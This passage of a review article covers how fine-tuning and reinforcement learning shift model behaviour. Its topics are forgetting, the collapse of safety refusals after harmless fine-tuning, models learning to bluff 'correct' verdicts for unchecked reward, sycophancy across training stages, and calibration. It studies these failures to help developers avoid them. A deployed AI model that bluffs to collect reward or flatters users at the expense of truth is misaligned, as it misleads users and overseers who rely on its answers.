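| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| OOD average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

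The scores decline from the start of fine-tuning. The researchers call the first column a peak, but its scores match those they give for the model before any fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model followed the same course, with its best scores on all four reported tests at checkpoint 0. The next checkpoint tested was number 200, so a brief early rise is possible, but none was observed.

The average also makes the recovery look more complete than it is. Reinforcement learning restored most of the loss on TruthfulQA but almost none of the nine-point loss on IFEval, so a developer who cares about instruction following would still prefer the original model in that respect. The average returned close to its starting value because the two knowledge scores rose more than four points above their own starting values.

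Reinforcement learning without SFT did worse on some of these tests. After 400 training steps starting from the original model, the safety score had dropped from 74.5 to 6.5 and the GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2. Jin and colleagues think the model was not yet good enough at the task to get useful rewards.

### When longer fine-tuning helps

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a different design in *EvoLM*. They fine-tuned copies of a billion-weight model on 100,000 maths examples for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs (passes through the examples). Maths scores levelled off at around 8 epochs, while scores on out-of-distribution tests of code, logic, tables and common sense peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined.

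Each of those points is a separate, completed run. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, towards the end of a run, and Qi and colleagues completed this reduction in every run. In a 32-epoch run, the learning rate would still be high after three epochs, so a checkpoint saved then might perform differently from a model trained for three epochs in total. Their result is therefore better evidence about how long to plan a run than about which checkpoint to take from a long one.

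In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend longer SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on the science questions of ARC Challenge rose by 10 points to over 90%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, rose by 30 points to 57% after 10,800 steps. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the model answered about 60 more correctly, far too many to be noise.

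They advise continuing SFT until the loss on held-out examples is within 2% of its minimum, and only then starting reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint brought larger gains but stopped at 51% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 57% from a saturated checkpoint. But on an easier set of 102,000 solutions, continuing SFT until the held-out loss had risen by more than 10% left much less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

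Ding and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found forgetting because those studies started from models already trained to follow instructions, while their own started from a plain pretrained model, Qwen-2.5-7B. But Jin and colleagues say they also started from base models, including Qwen-2.5-7B. If that description is correct, the difference in starting models can't be the whole explanation.

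The choice of OOD test probably matters more. In the card game, the test rule contradicts the training rule, so every example that teaches the model to count a king as 10 makes it harder to count one as 13. Science questions, however, need the same careful reasoning as maths solutions. Ding and colleagues' OOD tests covered only science questions, not instruction-following, truthfulness or refusals, so their result shows that long SFT can improve related reasoning, but not that it preserves everything else.

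Their training set was also larger and more varied. Repeating a small set gives the model more opportunity to memorise its details, which may partly explain the results in *EvoLM*. But repetition isn't the only cause. When Qi and colleagues trained on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, using each once, OOD scores fluctuated and sometimes fell as the dataset grew.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that well-chosen training settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, including in a model with 14 billion weights. Training for longer at a low learning rate caused no extra forgetting, but it improved performance on the new task less than training for two epochs at a higher rate did. A low rate doesn't always prevent losses, though. Jin and colleagues used 0.000001, which is low for SFT, and OOD accuracy still fell. Starting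 from a model with very long pretraining can also increase forgetting.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune the models further. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two such models on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The examples included no harmful requests or refusals. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests, and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The results are averages over two runs.

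| Model and method | Complied: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

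When all the weights were trained, refusals collapsed after five passes through 100 examples, or 25 training steps. These models refused most reliably before fine-tuning, so there was no later peak. The only hint of an early improvement came from LoRA training on 100 examples, but this did not protect every model. Guo and colleagues also made versions of the Llama model with extra refusal training, which at first complied with none of the harmful requests. After LoRA training on 100 examples, they complied with 11% and 24.5%.

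The training settings were harsh, with a learning rate for full fine-tuning 50 times the one Jin and colleagues used. The Llama model lost nearly a third of its MMLU advantage over random guessing in those 25 steps. Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are unusually fragile compared with general knowledge. The Qwen model's results support this better than the Llama model's, because its refusals collapsed while it lost less than a tenth of its MMLU advantage.

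Gentler training can leave refusals intact. In a control experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the Llama model's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before LoRA training on 100 ordinary examples and 1.00 after.

Some earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning weakens refusals because of a few unusual examples, whose gradients oppose the ones that support refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on only the 100 examples with the least conflict. This filtering reduced the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it. By one measure of conflict, the Llama model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

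### Why the loss of refusals can look sudden

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, and others in which models seemed stable for several steps and then failed quickly. The paper offers a geometric explanation for why a smooth change could look this sudden.

They assume that refusals depend mainly on a small number of directions in weight space. At first, the gradient of a harmless task may be almost perpendicular to those directions, so fine-tuning appears safe. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them then builds up like distance under constant acceleration, in proportion to t², where t is training time. Close to the weights that are best for refusals, the damage grows with the square of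 that movement:

damage ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

If the damage after 10 steps is one unit, it will be 16 units after 20 steps and 81 after 30. Someone who tests the model early may see almost nothing wrong. If the gradient points partly towards the sensitive directions from the beginning, the damage starts at once and grows with t² instead.

The theory applies only to the early part of training, and Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether the damage grows with t⁴. They tested a related prediction, that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, and found that it was. They also tested whether fine-tuning does more harm when it moves the weights further along those directions. This mostly held when they updated all the weights, but not with LoRA.

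In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) found that harmful requests activated a model's internal directions associated with refusal steadily less during fine-tuning, while compliance rose. They fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, so harmless data may have a different effect.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They measured how strongly answers respond to small changes in the weights. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer had increased 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions.

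In one of their tests, copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where in the network the fault lies, because that activity almost completely determines the next word, so the copy would have worked wherever the fault was.

The better evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one version of the Llama model, starting each answer with a two-word apology cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Ten examples or two words can hardly teach a model what is harmful, so much of that knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. Retraining the Llama models on safety examples left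 most other scores nearly unchanged, although in one case accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 10.6 points.

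## How honesty changes during reinforcement learning and preference training

A program can often check one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. For example, running code can prove that it has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. If training rewards both answers anyway, reinforcement learning may teach a model to give the uncheckable one whether or not it is true.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this happens. They showed models a Python function and asked whether it was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give a counterexample (an input on which the function fails). This earned a reward of r if a checker confirmed the failure, and nothing otherwise. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b without a check, so a model could bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still earn b. They measured honesty as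 the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy.

They trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt (eight here), and training raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average.

### When a training step raises honesty

If a model's counterexamples work with probability p, and a working one earns reward r, then reporting a bug earns pr on average, while bluffing earns b. On buggy programs alone, training would favour honesty whenever pr is greater than b.

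Half of the training programs had no bug, however, and for those "correct" was the right answer. As the model learns to say "correct" about them, it also becomes more likely to say it about buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o / W_t) · (c / b)

Let h be the probability that the model calls a particular program buggy. The product h(1 − h) is 1/4 when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. Undecided programs matter most, because GRPO can only compare the two verdicts if both appear in the group. The terms are:

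- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged over buggy programs in proportion to h(1 − h).
- W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and the correct programs.
- c is how much less "buggy" earns than "correct" on a correct program. In the code task this is b, so c/b is 1.
- s is how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program.

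The condition compares two opposing pushes. Buggy programs push the verdict towards "buggy" with strength W_t(p̃r − b), and correct programs push it towards "correct" with strength sW_oc. Honesty rises if the push towards "buggy" is stronger. Dividing both strengths by W_tb gives the formula.

For a coding model with 3 billion weights, the researchers measured s = 0.89 and W_o/W_t = 1.04 before reinforcement learning, so 1 + κ was about 1.92. The model's p̃ was 0.67. With b set at 0.3, the reward for a valid counterexample must exceed 1.92 × 0.3 / 0.67, or about 0.86, for honesty to rise from the first step. The simpler comparison, which uses the model's plain success rate of 0.735, gives a threshold of 0.41.

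With rewards between 0.41 and 0.86, honesty falls at first, then recovers if the model still produces some counterexamples. It recovers because the model soon becomes nearly unanimous about the correct programs, so W_o shrinks, κ falls towards zero, and the condition becomes close to p̃r/b > 1.

### Collapse, recovery and survival

The table shows four runs of the coding model. It gives the percentage of buggy programs that the model called buggy, which was 66% before training. The last column gives the percentage of correct programs that it called correct, which was 80% before training.

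| pr/b | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 100 | Correct programs, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 39 | 97 |
| 2.00 | 51 | 50 | 82 | 80 | 74 | 79 |
| 3.00 | 87 | 97 | 99 | 90 | 93 | 45 |

The honesty scores of the top two runs were indistinguishable from step 20 to step 60. One run never recovered, while the other reached 39% and was still rising when it ended. At a ratio of 2, honesty fell to 50% and then rose above its starting level. A developer who stopped at step 20 and blamed reinforcement learning for the drop would have discarded a run that made the model more honest.

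A model that scores zero may still report bugs in some training samples, because the test uses its most likely answer while training samples answers at random. Before giving up on a run, a developer can check whether the training samples still contain counterexamples, and whether the counterexamples' current success rate times r/b is above 1. If both hold, honesty may return, but recovery can be slow and incomplete. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 65% to 7% at a ratio of 1.25 and had recovered to only 49% by step 200, so its starting checkpoint was still the most honest.

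Paying more for counterexamples prevents the dip, but it causes a different error. The push towards "buggy" spills over onto correct programs, and it overwhelms the push in the other direction when

p̃r/b > 1 + W_oc / (s′W_tb)

where s′ measures how far updates on buggy programs move the verdict on correct ones. For the coding model, this ceiling is at a pr/b of about 2.15. In the run at 3, the model called only 13% of correct programs correct at step 30 and 45% at step 100. Averaged over the two kinds of program, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 73% before training.

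Honesty rises from the start of training only when pr/b is above about 2.1, which is almost the same as the ceiling. For this task, a developer who insists on avoiding any early dip in honesty will therefore probably set the ratio too high. Even at a ratio of 2, choosing a checkpoint by honesty alone would favour step 40, where the model called 82% of buggy programs buggy but only 65% of correct programs correct. At step 100 the figures were 74% and 79%, which are more balanced and at least as good on average.

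### Why the checker can rescue a run

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately gave the model a reward of 0.6 for claiming, without a valid proof, that the goal followed. If the goal didn't follow, the honest answer was to say so and list everything that did follow, which a checker could verify.

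The control replaced the checker with a random reward, given to honest verdicts with a probability of 77% to match the starting model's success rate. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. The starting model was 99% honest.

| pr/b | Reward | Runs | Lowest honesty | Honesty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.80 | Checker | 5 | 0% | 0% |
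| 0.93 | Checker | 2 | 40% and 7% | 76% and 35% |
| 0.95 | Checker | 4 | 6% to 48% | 68% to 85% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Lottery | 6 | 0% to 1% | 0% to 1% |
| 1.07 | Checker | 2 | 84% and 93% | 94% and 96% |
| 1.60 to 3.00 | Checker | 3 | 97% to 99% | 99% to 100% |

When pr/b is below 1, bluffing earns more reward, so honest attempts become rarer. But with the checker, the remaining attempts succeed more often as training continues. In the runs that started at 0.95, the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. Honesty recovered because the ratio passed 1 before honest attempts disappeared. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts equally, so the model's success rate stayed roughly the same and honesty collapsed in every run that started below 1.

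Close to the threshold, the outcome is partly luck. The two checked runs at 0.93 were equally honest through step 30, then the one that later recovered initially fell faster. One run at 0.95 was 72% honest at step 80, 42% at step 140 and 83% at step 160. These swings are too large to be explained by the sampling error of about 2.5 points, so even a real decline over several checkpoints doesn't show where a run will end.

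The researchers also simulated this race between bluffing and improvement. Before starting the runs on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded the simulation's prediction, which gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest. None of the three checked runs did, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, while all three lottery runs collapsed.

A collapsed model still represents the truth internally. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the starting model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Models also retained their knowledge when fine-tuning weakened their refusals.

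### Paying generously, then cutting the reward

A model that has already improved can stay honest under a less favourable reward, so Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training with the checker at a high r/b first, then cutting r once the model's current success rate times the new r/b is above 1.

Researchers trained the puzzle model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, without the deep dip seen in the runs that started at 0.95.

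On the harder puzzles, 200 steps of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then trained this improved model with the reward that had produced 20% to 47% honesty in the original model, and three runs ended at 78% to 82%. These runs had 200 more training steps in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. The researchers also didn't test the schedule on code, where a permanently generous reward does the most harm.

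All these models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights, and each code setting was run only once. The researchers also built the temptation into the tasks by choosing not to check "correct" against hidden tests, though they could have. Their honesty measure covers a single verdict, so when they trained the coding model only on buggy programs, it scored 100% by calling every program buggy, including the correct ones. The measure also leaves out how confident a model says it is, and whether its honesty depends on what it believes about the grader.

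### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. Tests of sycophancy usually include a user who states a view or objects to an answer, unlike TruthfulQA, on which scores fell during SFT.

A common explanation for sycophancy blames preference training: people like answers that agree with them, so the reward model learns to favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the exp(λr) rule for the ideal result of RLHF, in which r is the answer's reward. Suppose the user holds a false belief and a share q of the model's answers agree with it. Training changes that share by

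q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(λr) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model nearly always corrects the user, q(1 − q) is close to zero, so moderate optimisation changes sycophancy little. Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the result depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers, so the direction can reverse.

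For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 1, while every correcting answer scores 0.3. The share of answers that agree falls to 42% at λ = 2 but rises to 78% at λ = 6, so honesty would peak partway through training.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible, but their experiments don't show one in a training run. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic ones on the rest. The net effect of preference training therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

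Human preferences for agreement also seem fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than it was rejected, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

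### Where sycophancy appears during training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy at the end of each major training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures whether a model's personal advice flatters the user or avoids saying anything unwelcome. On all three tests, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

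| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
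| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the Perez test, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning rather than preference training.

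These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts increases in some cases and decreases in others, but they count against the broader claim that preference training is usually the main source of sycophancy. The three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so this isn't a direct test of RLHF with a separate reward model. Preference training may also have had an indirect influence, because other companies' preference-trained chat models generated much of the SFT data.

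In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. The team tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

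Models mostly started giving way to users' objections after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their answers, but every model with further training gave way more often than its pretrained version. Tülu 3 gave way most often after SFT and less often after preference training, which is consistent with the SycEval results. Olmo 2 gave way more often after each stage.

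The wording of the objection also affects how often a model changes a correct answer. Llama 3.1, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3, changed at most about 20% of its correct answers when the user simply objected, whether its confidence in them was low or high. When the user proposed another answer, it switched about half the time. This may help explain its high SycEval score, since SycEval uses increasingly forceful objections backed by arguments and citations.

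A falling score can also be misleading, because a later checkpoint may change its answer less often only because it has become more confident, even though the user's opinion influences it just as much. A user's claim changes the answer only if it reduces the log-odds of the model's original answer by more than that answer's lead. A claim that reduces the log-odds by 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made these leads roughly 2 to 20 times larger.

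Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. In most histories, the tendency to give in to the user was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 11 percentage points.

The timing seems to depend more on the data than on the name of the training stage. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, user disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 points. This effect grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, which introduced instruction-following examples. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during SFT.

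### Looking for a peak in honesty

Two of the SycEval curves suggest a peak in honesty. Olmo 3 was least likely to abandon correct answers after SFT, and its score then worsened by 7.4 points. SmolLM3 has a larger peak that the table doesn't show, at a checkpoint Yang and colleagues tested between pretraining and SFT. The model abandoned only 24.5% of its correct answers at that checkpoint, compared with 65.9% before that stage of training and 53.4% after SFT. But it wasn't yet a finished assistant, and on the Perez test most of its increase in sycophancy had already happened by then.

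These comparisons use models from the ends of training stages, so they can't show whether honesty peaks within a single run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested several checkpoints within their runs. They trained a 3-billion-weight model with language-model judges that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony, and compared it with models trained to do the opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of a reversal. However, they had selected 20 qualities likely to encourage sycophancy, whereas 20 chosen at random had effects in both directions. The growing difference also doesn't show whether either group peaked earlier.

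The questions a model fails on can also change while its average score stays the same. Huang and Cai found that, in models that went through SFT, the pretrained checkpoint predicted little about which questions would make the released model give in, while the checkpoint after preference training predicted most of them. A developer who tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore miss the later one's worst failures.

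## How calibration worsens as accuracy improves

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a low confidence estimate, because the user then knows to check it. In some training runs, accuracy keeps rising while confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. Developers can correct some of these errors in confidence after training, so whether an earlier checkpoint would help depends on the kind of error.

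### Three measures of confidence

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The confidence can be a probability taken from the network's output or a number the model writes after its answer. The table groups 100 imaginary answers into bins by confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
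|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here that is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.16. The model's average confidence is 76%, but only 60% of its answers are right.

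The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The average over all 100 answers is 0.222.

AUC, which some papers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,425 pairs and the two answers tie in 700, so the AUC is (1,425 + 350) / 2,400, or 0.74. Perfect separation would give 1, and assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5.

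A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUC no better than chance. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6 and 60 were correct, its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help decide which answers to check.

### Why classifiers become overconfident

Classifiers usually train on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Even after a network gets nearly every training example right, it can reduce this loss by making its predictions more confident.

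Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and its confidence rises from 90% to 99% on every example without changing any answer. If all its answers on the training examples are right, the training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. If 90% of its answers on new examples are right, the loss on those examples rises from 0.325 to 0.470.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that calibration worsened as accuracy improved in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network's final expected calibration error was 12.67%.

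Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked expected calibration error (ECE) in two image classifiers and in a Llama model fine-tuned on science questions. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. One of the image classifiers was poorly calibrated at epoch 40, best calibrated at epoch 60 and worse again at epoch 200. It ended up almost as confident about images it had been uncertain about at epoch 60 as about the easy ones.

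Xie and colleagues use the early checkpoint as a reference rather than releasing it. They train a model with a penalty for moving away from the early checkpoint's predictions, to try to keep its uncertainty while still gaining accuracy.

Language models are also pretrained with log loss, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that pretraining should produce good calibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence would be an easy way to reduce the loss on new text. Most pretraining data is new to the model, so overconfidence raises the training loss too. An image classifier that sees the same pictures hundreds of times has mostly learned their labels, so its training loss no longer penalises overconfidence.

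SFT usually uses a smaller dataset and may train on it more than once. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident after SFT regardless of the dataset. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reduced the calibration error, with little loss of accuracy, by using label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the training answer slightly below 100%.

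### What happens when only correctness earns a reward

In RLVR, a right answer typically earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, whatever the model's confidence. Unlike in the bluffing experiments, wrong answers earn no reward, but a confident mistake scores the same as a hesitant one.

The reward also encourages the model to concentrate its probability. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, it can earn more by moving the other 40% to right answers. The reward is highest when all the probability is on right answers, whether one or several, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go too far when they argue, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that the best policy puts it all on a single right answer. Still, the reward gives the model no reason to keep alternatives, and the habit of concentrating on one answer can carry over to problems it gets wrong.

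Over about 120 steps of GRPO training on maths problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows averages over five maths tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUC | 0.776 | 0.749 |

The paper gives the starting AUC as 0.796, but its scores on the five tests average 0.776.

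Ma and colleagues conclude that calibration got worse, based on a rise in positive calibration error. This measure includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By the paper's formula, it is part of expected calibration error (ECE) and can't be larger than it. Yet the paper reports a value of 0.362 after training and an ECE of 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the measure could have risen because slightly overconfident bins stopped being overconfident as accuracy improved, and so dropped out of the average.

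The AUC results are better evidence of a decline, especially for the confidence the model states in words. The average AUC for stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, with drops on all five tests. After training, stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tracks AUC throughout training. Here AUC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question, with confidence taken as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. With both GRPO and a related algorithm, AUC declined gradually as accuracy improved. Neither this study nor the one by Ma and colleagues reports an early improvement in calibration, so both show a steady decline rather than the peak seen in classifiers.

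Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, GRPO increases the average confidence gap between right and wrong answers, but a larger average gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose three pairs each have a gap of 0.1 in favour of the right answer. If the gaps become 2, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.6, but two of the three pairs are now in the wrong order.

CAPO, an alternative to GRPO, gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order and less to pairs that the model already separates well. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and its accuracy with CAPO was similar or better.

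In one study, calibration improved as accuracy rose. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199. This fall may be weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%, and a model that always stated 91% confidence would show roughly the same fall. AUC also improved, from 0.644 to 0.775, which higher accuracy alone wouldn't cause. The final AUC varied considerably across the three runs, with a reported uncertainty of 0.062. It is unclear why these results conflict with those of Ma and colleagues.

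In *Prospective Hindsight*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a model predicted whether its own answers to science questions would succeed. The failure rate among its predicted successes fell from 75.3% to 34.2% during training, even without a reward for good predictions. Here too, a model that always predicted success would seem to improve on this measure as its accuracy rose. In longer conversations, the models' main error was to doubt actions that turned out to be right, so reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model overconfident.

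### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy, RLCR, asks the model to state a confidence c and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 20% confidence scores −0.04. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when the stated confidence c equals p.

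Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can reduce accuracy. A model's more confident answers are usually more accurate, so training an overconfident model to be less confident can also make it less likely to answer correctly. Their method, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence.

The table compares these methods on maths in the two studies that used Qwen3-8B. All the results use stated confidence.

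| Training | Accuracy, Ma | ECE, Ma | Accuracy, Fan | ECE, Fan | AUC, Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 |

In both studies, RLCR reduced ECE but was 1 to 2 points less accurate than GRPO. DCPO was the most accurate of the four methods in both, but its ECE was low only in the study by its inventors.

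Fan and colleagues propose reading a model's confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, which lets training adjust it directly. When their model answered only the half of the maths questions it was most confident about, it got 98.6% right, compared with 92.7% for GRPO.

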